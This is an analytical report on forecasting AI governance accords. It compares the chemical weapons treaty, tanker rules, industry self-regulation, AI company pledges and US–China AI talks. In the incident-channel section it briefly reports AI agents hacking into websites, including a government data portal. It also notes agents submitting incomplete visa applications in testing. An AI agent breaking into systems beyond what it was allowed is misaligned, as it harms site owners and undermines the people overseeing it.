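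### When business wanted the treaty

Chemical companies had as many secrets to protect as biotechnology companies, but they helped get the CWC through the US Senate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism*, the industry was closely involved in the negotiations to protect its interests, and its main trade association then backed ratification unconditionally. *Business backs the CWC* quotes letters of support from trade associations for drug, biotechnology and smaller chemical companies.

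Chemical manufacturers had a financial reason to support the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't join. The White House's *Industry, business support CWC* cites the manufacturers' estimate that failing to ratify would put $500 million to $600 million of trade a year at risk. The burden of complying was small by comparison. The treaty would cover fewer than 2,000 companies, of which over 90% would mainly have to fill out a two-page form each year and only about 140 were likely to face routine inspections. These figures come from a group campaigning for ratification, so they probably favor the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that the Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds it needed.

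As with the ozone treaty, a penalty for staying out gave companies a reason to want their government in.

The sums in AI are much larger. As of the spring, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, though not all of it is for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The chip designer Nvidia took in $96.2 billion in the three months to late July, $89 billion of it from data centres, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion* (2026). The four companies' planned spending is over a thousand times the annual trade that chemical makers feared losing, though this compares investment with trade, and the older figure is in 1990s dollars.

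Companies with large sums invested in AI could push for or against an accord. A cap on training would threaten the return on that investment, so most of these companies would have a reason to oppose it. But chip sellers might favour an accord that reopened markets. Baker and colleagues point out that if governments could verify how buyers use exported chips, they could replace some of the current country-wide bans with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more.

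### Rules that go out of date

A rule about AI also has to keep up with the technology. The closest precedent is the American control on exports of powerful computers, which required a licence for machines above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace the limit from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 190,000 for sales to countries such as China and Russia in 2002. The rules varied by country, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they imply that the limit doubled about every year. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that had defined a high-performance computer in 1992.

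Raising the limit didn't solve the problem. The GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) counted five revisions since 1993. The latest limit was 28,000 MTOPS, but people were already linking ordinary, uncontrolled computers into clusters that reached about 70,000. Government and industry experts told the GAO that the measure itself was no longer valid, and the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted a different one in December 2005. Spreading one AI training run over several data centres could defeat a size limit in the same way.

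In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate sales to other countries. They modified the agreement in 1986, 1990 and 1994. When the United States raised its limit to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, Japan protested and raised its limit only to 1,500. The agreement survived a decade of rapid change, but its parties were close allies, and each revision allowed their companies to sell more.

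A cap on AI training would have to tighten over time, because better algorithms let developers do more under a fixed limit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the pace of this progress by finding later models that match earlier ones with less computing, though its data are too limited to show whether progress differs for larger models. If the computing needed fell by two-thirds a year (an invented rate), a cap left unchanged for five years would allow a system that would have needed 243 times the capped amount when the parties signed. To prevent that, the parties would have to lower the limit on their companies every year.

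Thresholds that trigger duties, such as testing or reporting, go out of date differently. Unless governments raise them, duties meant for a few leading developers will come to cover many others. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counts 23 models above that threshold at the end of 2024 and projects 165 by the end of 2028, with a 5% chance of more than 306. It projects that the number above 10^26 operations will rise from none to 81 over the same period.

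### What to change in a forecast

| Factor | Main outcome | Direction | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual use | Signature | Down, most of all for bans on military uses of AI | A rough number |
| Commercial stakes | Signature | Down if a rule exposes secrets or blocks sales, up if staying out costs trade | A sign only |
| Speed of change | Survival | Down if every party must approve each revision | A sign, plus a rough number for how often revisions come due |

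Laplace's rule gives a 95% chance of an agreement when military uses are easy to distinguish from civilian ones and 38% when they aren't. Given the flaws in the data, I would halve the chance of signing a ban on military AI if the starting rate came from agreements on missiles, warships or aircraft. A rate from nuclear or chemical agreements already reflects much of this difficulty, so I would cut it less. Dual use also makes cheating harder to detect, but the cut of 10 to 20 points to compliance for missing verification already covers that, and a further cut would count the same problem twice. I would leave the survival estimate unchanged because no state has left the one agreement in the dead zone.

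Commercial stakes could raise or lower the chance that an accord is signed, and two treaties are too few to estimate the size of the effect. A forecaster can ask which companies would gain from the draft, which would lose, and what would happen to companies in countries that stay out.

The computer controls suggest that an AI accord would need revising every eighteen months to three years because the technology changes so quickly. If each revision had a 5% chance of breaking up the accord (another invented figure), it would have a 74% chance of surviving six revisions in ten years and an 86% chance of surviving three. An unrevised cap would avoid that risk. Compliance might even improve, because developers could build better systems without exceeding the cap, but it would have less effect every year.

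## How do agreements fare when private companies must carry them out?

Governments can bring private companies under an agreement by binding themselves and then regulating their own companies, as members of the Montreal Protocol did with the makers of CFCs. Companies can also make promises directly, as leading AI developers did to the White House in 2023. An agreement between governments can fail if a government never passes the law it promised or if its companies disobey that law. A company can make a promise without a new law, but it usually faces no penalty for breaking that promise.

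### When governments regulate their companies

Passing the national laws needed to bind companies to a treaty can take years, as it has under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each member must declare plants, admit inspectors, and apply the treaty's bans to people and companies on its territory. The treaty entered into force in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the American law until October 1998, and inspectors did not visit American companies until 2000. The US chemical industry had supported ratification, so a government with reluctant companies could easily take longer. In the early 2020s, only about six in ten members had laws covering all the main measures, according to the OPCW, which runs the inspections.

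Chemical companies seem to have complied with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The best-known violators are governments, and there is no well-known case of routine inspectors finding a company making chemical weapons at a declared plant. But these inspectors visit only the plants that governments declare, and for most commercial plants they give five days' notice and can stay just 24 hours. Companies also gave up little by complying because very few wanted to make nerve agents, whereas a cap on AI training would stop developers from building the product they most want to sell.

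Oil tankers are a harder test, because shipowners saved money by breaking the rules. After delivering its cargo, a tanker would take on seawater as ballast, wash out its tanks and pump the oily water into the sea. Governments tried two kinds of rule. One limited how much oil a ship could discharge, and the other required owners of large tankers to install equipment that left less oily water to dump. Depending on the ship's age, the equipment was separate ballast tanks, a system that washes the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water, or both.

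*Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) compared the two rules and found much higher compliance with the equipment rule. By the early 1990s, well over 90% of large tankers had the required equipment. Both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and both gave companies a strong financial reason to cheat. This makes the comparison better than one between the chemical and biological weapons treaties, which differ in much more than their inspections.

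The discharge limit was easy to break, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that dumping saves a shipowner $10,000 per voyage, that officials detect 2% of illegal discharges, that 20% of those cases end in a conviction, and that the fine is $50,000. The expected fine is 0.02 × 0.2 × $50,000, or $200. Dumping would be unprofitable only if the fine exceeded $2.5 million. Detection was difficult in practice because a tanker could dump at night, far from land, and an official who found an oil slick still had to prove which ship had left it.

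Inspectors in any port could see whether a tanker had separate ballast tanks, and inspectors could often catch violations earlier, during construction. The port's government could also detain the ship, which cost the owner money every day. Mitchell's book on these rules, *Intentional oil pollution at sea*, contrasts deterrence with "coerced compliance". A companion article, Mitchell (1994), attributes the success to rules that prevented most violations.

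Most shipping states had opposed the equipment rule, arguing that discharge limits could protect the sea as well at lower cost. That would have been true if shipowners had obeyed the limits. But a properly equipped tanker could still dump some oil, so the equipment rule's compliance rate overstates its effect on pollution.

A cap on the size of training runs resembles the tanker discharge limit, because it governs what companies do with machines they already own. A rule requiring slow connections between groups of chips, which Scher and Thiergart considered promising, resembles the equipment rule. So few companies make advanced chips that governments could enforce this rule at the factory. A forecaster should expect much better compliance with it than with a cap on training runs, although the tanker case cannot be used to estimate how much better.

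### When an industry promises to police itself

The American chemical industry's trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Member companies promised to reduce pollution and accidents and to involve the public. According to the researcher Jennifer Nash, trade associations tend to impose such codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

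Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that when one chemical company has an accident, people distrust all of them, so much of the harm falls on companies that did nothing wrong. This shared reputation creates three problems for self-regulation. A company can benefit from the industry's better reputation without joining the industry's programme (free riding). The worst polluters may be the most eager to join, because they have the most to gain from looking responsible (adverse selection). And a company that has joined may relax its efforts, because membership already makes it look good (moral hazard).

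King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They found no evidence that members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. If anything, members improved more slowly. They concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that the sample covered 1,500 companies and that the analysis accounted for differences in plant size and products (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). He noted that the programme cost members little and had no means of enforcement. A manager at Georgia-Pacific, a member, replied that her company believed in the programme's goals.

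The study is fairly strong evidence because it measured pollution, not what companies said about their policies. Members may still have differed from other companies in ways the analysis missed, such as having already made the easiest cuts. An earlier Australian study, Cunningham (1994) in *Policing Pollution*, also found collective action problems in Responsible Care, meaning that each company had a reason to leave the effort to others.

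The trade magazine Chemical Processing describes a later version of Responsible Care with mandatory compliance and auditing, which it calls remarkable for a scheme that began as a defence against regulation. King and Lenox's result applies to the earlier version, which had no sanctions, so it doesn't show whether the audited version worked.

### How AI companies kept their 2023 promises

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, label AI-generated audio and images, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

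Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. For each indicator, a company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 363 of 480 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

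| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | 16 | 53.3% |
| Frontier Model Forum members | 6 | 74.4% |
| Other companies | 10 | 40.7% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association for AI safety whose members at the time were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. All six scored at least 66%, and no other company scored above 54%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points. Membership may not have caused the higher scores, though. The six are large developers with the staff to write safety documents, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories already had business practices that fitted the promises.

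These percentages aren't compliance rates. A company that kept a promise without publishing evidence scored zero, which understates compliance, but other scoring choices overstate it. Half of the companies don't make audio or image models, so they met most of the commitment on labelling such content without doing anything. Leaving that commitment out lowers the overall average from 53% to about 47%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for useful steps even when a company did something that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

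Companies did best on promises that required little of them or helped them sell their products. All 16 reported what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had formal agreements to share non-public information with the US government, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority. The companies averaged 34% on paying outsiders to report flaws.

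Companies scored worst on their promise to protect model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits their other results. Eleven companies scored zero and none got all three points, so the other five could have earned at most 10 of the 48 possible points, or 21%. Some of the eleven may have withheld information for security reasons, and the promise hardly applied to others because they mostly don't develop models.

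The 2023 commitments also show that an agreement can survive without much compliance. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the companies' promises, which were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. If a law replaced them, a careless forecaster would count that as the end of an agreement, even though the companies would have stronger obligations.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

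At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each company would set its own limits for intolerable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. Four more companies signed later. Around a dozen of the 20 published a framework by the deadline or soon after. xAI's framework was a draft, which the company promised to finalise within three months but finished in about six.

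Publication is easy to check, but it is much harder to forecast whether a company would stop, because the company sets its own limits and judges whether a model has crossed them.

Anthropic's own safety policy had included a similar promise since September 2023, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The company dropped that unconditional pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

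Anthropic's change reflects a problem similar to the one Lenox found in chemicals. A company that pauses alone bears the whole burden and may let its rivals catch up, while everyone shares the benefit. Forecasters should therefore give a pledge by a single developer a lower chance of surviving than the same pledge by all the leading developers, especially when the race is close.

### The White House Accord

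On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Under the Accord, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains, each company should have four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for attempts to hack other systems
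- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no agency supervises it. There are also no standards for who can be an auditor, what auditors must test, or how independent of the company they must be, and companies don't have to publish the results.

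Officials have started to fill some of the gaps. Trump created a task force on 4 October to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Its head, Jay Clayton, said on 17 October that the government had to turn the companies' promises into action, and that the task force was considering mandatory incident reports (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026)). He cited a case in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted incomplete visa applications on a State Department website during testing.

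On 3 December, the task force met the signatories, with SpaceX representing its subsidiary xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they set, according to the White House.

| Promise | Deadline | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" |
| Announce a process for internal controls | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to" |
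| Have minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | "committed to" |
| Independent board committee meets to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" |

None of these dates had arrived by the time of the meeting, so there is no compliance record yet. Wang and colleagues' scores are a rough starting point, since their study included five of the six signatories: OpenAI (83%), Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Meta (67%) and Nvidia (50%), an average of 71%. If each score were the chance that the company will publicly show it has kept a particular promise, and the companies acted independently, the chance that all five would do so is 0.83 × 0.80 × 0.77 × 0.67 × 0.50, or 17%. If their outcomes were as strongly correlated as possible, the chance would be 50%, Nvidia's score.

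Both figures are probably too low for the promise to hire an auditor, because it has a fixed date and is clearer than most of the 2023 promises. But the question's resolution criteria matter more. The White House and the companies both want the Accord to look successful, so a question that resolves on a White House statement should get a much higher probability than one that requires every company to name its auditor.

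Some signatories are also trying to set standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own standards body by the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Li (2026) relays more of that reporting in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The body would set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The White House had considered a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. Both companies later signed the Accord, which suggests that it demanded less of them than the regulator would have.

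Cooperation between rivals carries a legal risk too. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. An industry body that punished members for moving too fast might face more such suits. The briefing also describes legislation that could offer a way around this risk. Illinois has passed a law requiring safety audits, California has created a process for validating AI auditors, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which has many of the same requirements. If the act passed, the Accord's promises would gain the legal penalties they lack.

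People outside an agreement can't judge whether a company is following rules they haven't seen. In August, the government met the leading AI companies to clarify its approach to frontier models but kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

Companies can also choose which pledges to sign. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and six governments have backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Companies that sign agree to some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong. When Canada announced its support, Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

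### Which features go with success?

| Rule or promise | Companies covered | Could outsiders check? | Penalty | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (commercial plants) | Under 2,000 in the US alone | Yes, at declared plants | National law | No well-known violation at a declared plant |
| Tanker equipment | Many | Yes, in port | Detention of the ship | Nearly full compliance |
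| Tanker discharge limits | Many | Rarely | Fines, if proved | Much worse |
| Responsible Care, before it added sanctions | Many | Yes, using pollution data | None | No faster improvement than non-members |
| 2023 White House commitments | 16 | Only through companies' own publications | None | Evidence for 53% of indicators |

In these cases, agreements involving few companies did not consistently do better. The White House needed promises from only 16 companies and got mixed results, while the chemical treaty covers thousands of plants. Having few companies may help governments reach an agreement, as it probably did with CFCs.

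Checks and penalties matter more, and they seem to work only together. The discharge limits carried fines, but officials could rarely prove a violation. Researchers could measure how much Responsible Care members polluted, but nobody punished those that did badly. Only the two arrangements with both features have good records, and one of them asked companies to give up very little. Five cases can't prove this, and writers on AI already know most of them, so the list has the same selection problems as the famous nuclear treaties.

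The evidence on outside auditors is thinner. Shipowners pay private firms to certify their tankers, so an auditor paid by the company can be useful, but port officials can also inspect the ships and detain them. The Accord gives nobody comparable powers. A company could comply by hiring an auditor on time, yet learn nothing that changes how it trains or releases its models.

For a promise with no checks or penalties, the 2023 scores are the best available starting point if the forecaster picks the ones that fit the promise. Within 17 months, a leading developer had published evidence of keeping about three-quarters of its promises, and other signatories about 40%. When a promise is expensive or involves company secrets, the 17% average for protecting model weights is a closer match.

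## What became of the AI pledges states have made since 2023?

Like AI companies, governments have done best on the promises that required little of them. Since 2023 they have promised to meet again, set up new bodies and publish reports, and they have nearly always done so, though often late. They have promised much less about how they will build or use AI, and outsiders can't check whether they have kept most of those promises.

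### Who signed what

Two series of summits produced most of the multilateral texts. One began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The Dutch government started the other, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), in The Hague, and it continued in Seoul and A Coruña, Spain. None of the texts is legally binding.

| Text | Date | Backers | United States | China |
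|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action (military) | February 2023 | About 60 states | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | 27 states and the EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul blueprint (military) | September 2024 | 61 states | Yes | No |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | About 60 states | No | Yes |
| A Coruña document (military) | February 2026 | 35 states | No | No |
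| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | 86 states at first | Yes | Yes |

The United States and China both backed three of the seven texts, all of them general. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and agreed to cooperate on understanding the risks. The New Delhi declaration attracted the most countries, but it mainly listed voluntary initiatives. The A Coruña document went into more detail on subjects such as chains of command and national oversight, and only 35 of the 85 governments at the summit signed it. A large number of signatories may therefore show only that a text commits governments to little.

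Both American refusals came after Donald Trump returned to office. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. Britain also refused to sign the Paris statement, arguing that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and paid too little attention to national security. A year later both governments signed in New Delhi, so a refusal at one summit doesn't mean a government has left the series.

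The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though not China or Russia. Endorsing states say they will take steps such as reviewing the legality of AI weapons and adding safeguards for switching off systems that behave in unintended ways, but they don't have to report whether they have done so.

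The Council of Europe's convention is the only binding treaty in the group. Its parties must keep their public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they have more freedom in how they handle private companies. The treaty exempts national security. The United States, Britain, the EU and seven others signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. At the start of 2026 it had about 17 signatories and no ratifications.

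Governments also make AI pledges in pairs. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers issued a joint statement backing international rules on military AI and a role for the United Nations in making them. Neither country promised to change anything its own forces do. China had declined to sign the last two REAIM texts, so its support for rules in principle is a poor guide to whether it will accept specific ones.

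### Eighteen promises

A follow-through rate is the share of promises with a clear outcome that governments carried out. The table below lists 18 of the best-known promises. Scores for multilateral promises cover events through the end of February 2026, just after the New Delhi summit, and scores for US–China promises cover events through early December 2026. The list therefore omits the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026, and the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI, due at the same time.

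| Promise | Where and when made | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hold a meeting* | | | |
| Follow-up summit with South Korea as co-host | Bletchley, November 2023 | Six months | Seoul, May 2024, about three weeks late |
| Summit in France | Bletchley, November 2023 | One year | Paris, February 2025, three months late |
| Summit in India | Paris, February 2025 | None | New Delhi, February 2026 |
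| Meeting of states endorsing the Political Declaration | November 2023 | Early 2024 | Maryland, March 2024 |
| Second summit on military AI | The Hague, February 2023 | None | Seoul, September 2024 |
| US–China talks on AI | California, November 2023 | None | One meeting, Geneva, May 2024 |
| US–China dialogue on AI | Beijing, May 2026 | None | First round, New York, September 2026 |
| Next round of that dialogue | Washington, September 2026 | November 2026 | Unconfirmed |
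| *Create a body* | | | |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Seoul, May 2024 | None | Launched November 2024 |
| Global commission on military AI | The Hague, February 2023 | None | Set up; published its report in September 2025 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | New York, September 2024 | None | Created August 2025; members appointed February 2026 |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | Washington, September 2026 | None | No public sign that it is running |
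| *Publish a report* | | | |
| Scientific report on AI risks | Bletchley, November 2023 | Before the next summit | Interim version May 2024, full version January 2025 |
| Proposals on thresholds for severe risk | Seoul, May 2024 | Before the Paris summit | No agreed thresholds |
| *Limit conduct* | | | |
| Take the Political Declaration's measures | 2023 | None | No reporting |
| Apply the Council of Europe's convention | Vilnius, September 2024 | None | Not in force at the start of 2026 |
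| Keep humans in control of nuclear weapons use | Lima, November 2024 | None | No known breach, and no checks |
| Keep humans involved in major military operations | Shenzhen, November 2026 | None | No written text, and no checks |

Twelve of the 18 have a clear outcome, and governments carried out 11 of those.

| Kind of promise | Promises | Clear outcome | Kept | Follow-through rate | Laplace estimate |
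|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a meeting | 8 | 7 | 7 | 100% | 89% |
| Create a body | 4 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 80% |
| Publish a report | 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Limit conduct | 4 | 0 | – | – | – |
| All | 18 | 12 | 11 | 92% | 86% |

The 92% follow-through rate covers meetings, bodies and reports, and applying it to a limit on AI development would be a mistake. Even the perfect record for meetings is based on only seven cases, so the true rate for meetings could plausibly be as low as 63%.

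The rate of kept promises is much lower if late delivery counts as failure. Five of the promises with clear outcomes had deadlines, and governments met two of them, for the Maryland meeting and the interim scientific report. They held the Seoul and Paris summits late and did not deliver the thresholds at all. A forecaster who expected a second summit by early May 2024 would have been wrong, although governments held it later that month. For forecasting whether a promised AI meeting will take place on time, 40% is a better starting point than 100%, though five cases are very few and governments missed two of the deadlines by three months or less.

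Some of the scores depend on how one interprets or classifies a pledge. The United States and China said they would hold talks on AI and held one meeting. If they promised to keep talking, they broke the promise, and the rate for meetings falls to 6 out of 7, or 86%. The thresholds could also belong with the limits on conduct, because their purpose was to define when a model was too dangerous without safeguards. That change alone would make the record 1 out of 1 for reports and 0 out of 1 for limits on conduct.

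No one collects evidence on whether states have kept their promises to limit their conduct, so the absence of a known breach shouldn't count as compliance.

### One meeting in Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Diplomats and security officials from the two countries met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology.

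That November in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement had no enforcement or reporting provisions. It came from the leaders' meeting, so it did not depend on progress in the talks between officials.

In May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing, the US and China agreed to open a dialogue on AI. They held the first round that September, alongside trade negotiations in New York. Wallstreetcn's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that China's vice premier, He Lifeng, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the AI talks. Both also lead the trade negotiations.

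China's commerce ministry called the September round the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The 28-month gap since the 2024 Geneva talks and the change of officials also suggest that the round started a new accord. A forecaster who treated it as a continuation would instead count the Geneva talks as having survived a long interruption.

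The link to trade may help the dialogue, because trade negotiators meet often and both governments have strong reasons to keep meeting. But if the trade truce collapses, the AI talks could collapse with it. In 2022 China stopped its climate talks with the United States over a visit to Taiwan, and a dispute over chips could likewise stop an AI dialogue run by trade negotiators.

### Did the November exchange take place?

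Days after the first round, Xi made a state visit to Washington. The two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

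The Taiwanese outlet UDN later reported that the two sides had held several rounds of preparation on the agenda and participants and had confirmed the 27th as the date (UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as set for that month. By early December there was no clear public confirmation that it had taken place. The governments may still have met the deadline, since they don't always publicise talks between officials, though both publicised the September round within days.

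Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Neither government's September text specifies who must take part in the exchange, so a lenient judge could count this conversation. But the separate date of 27 November suggests that officials saw the promised round as something else. Governments have kept 8 out of 8 promises to meet if the round took place, and 7 out of 8 (88%) if it didn't. A forecaster's score on this question would depend much more on whether its wording required a formal session and an official announcement than on the difference between those two records.

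### Does the incident channel work?

On 10 November Bessent said the two governments had agreed to establish the channel, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports from the same speech that they "are establishing" it. Both phrases imply the channel was not yet running. By early December there was no public sign that either side had used or tested it.

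The channel's rules were also unsettled. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a hack that used AI, or a market crash.

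Chinese officials seem to have seen the same gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the negotiations. Its commentary, carried in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed three aims for the November round. The first was a shared way of grading AI risks. The second was rules for the channel, covering which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share, and what happens when a government fails to report. The third was to bring more countries into the discussion.

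The two governments would need to agree on which incidents must be reported before they could tell whether the channel had been used properly. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese government database and Washington decided the breach was too small to report, Beijing might call that a violation, while Washington could argue that it had kept its promise. Such a breach is realistic, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, cited in The Straits Times, argues that it is unclear how either government could show that a similar incident between the United States and China wasn't a deliberate attack.

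Ten weeks without a working channel is not unusually slow. Washington and Moscow signed the first nuclear hotline agreement on 20 June 1963 and had the line running 71 days later, on 30 August. But that agreement already specified the equipment and the cable route. The US–China announcement specified neither, so it was closer to an agreement in principle, and the period to compare with those 71 days arguably hasn't begun.

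The announcement also set no deadline for the channel, so a forecaster who wants to know whether it will work could choose a date and an observable event, such as both governments confirming a test call by June 2027.

### The understanding that nobody wrote down

The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on military AI. He gave two versions of it. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", where SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

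The second version is much narrower. It might let a commander approve an operation and then leave an AI system to choose hundreds of targets, whereas the first would require a person to be involved in each choice. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the American administration has not explained which it means. Even under the first version, a person who had only seconds to approve a target might count as "involved".

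VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the understanding. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen covers nuclear war. In the Chinese account, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's report did not mention limits on military systems.

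Trump's description was vaguer than Bessent's. He said he and Xi both thought minimal guardrails would be good, but when a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that they hadn't discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

In the Shenzhen case, only American officials have described a specific promise about military operations, so Beijing could deny having made it without withdrawing anything it has published. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The 2015 cyber pledge also had no public joint text, but both governments announced it.

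The understanding may still matter, because if Xi did agree, his commanders may hear about it and a later dialogue could put it in writing. An agreed text on all major operations would go further than the Lima statement, which covered only decisions about nuclear weapons. For now, a forecaster should not count Bessent's account as a signed accord, and a question about whether China will comply with it can't be resolved fairly.

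### Why these accords look more durable than they are

The 18 promises belong to 11 accords, if each summit series counts as one accord. Ten have not visibly ended, which suggests a survival rate of 91%. The exception is the Geneva talks, which were held only once.

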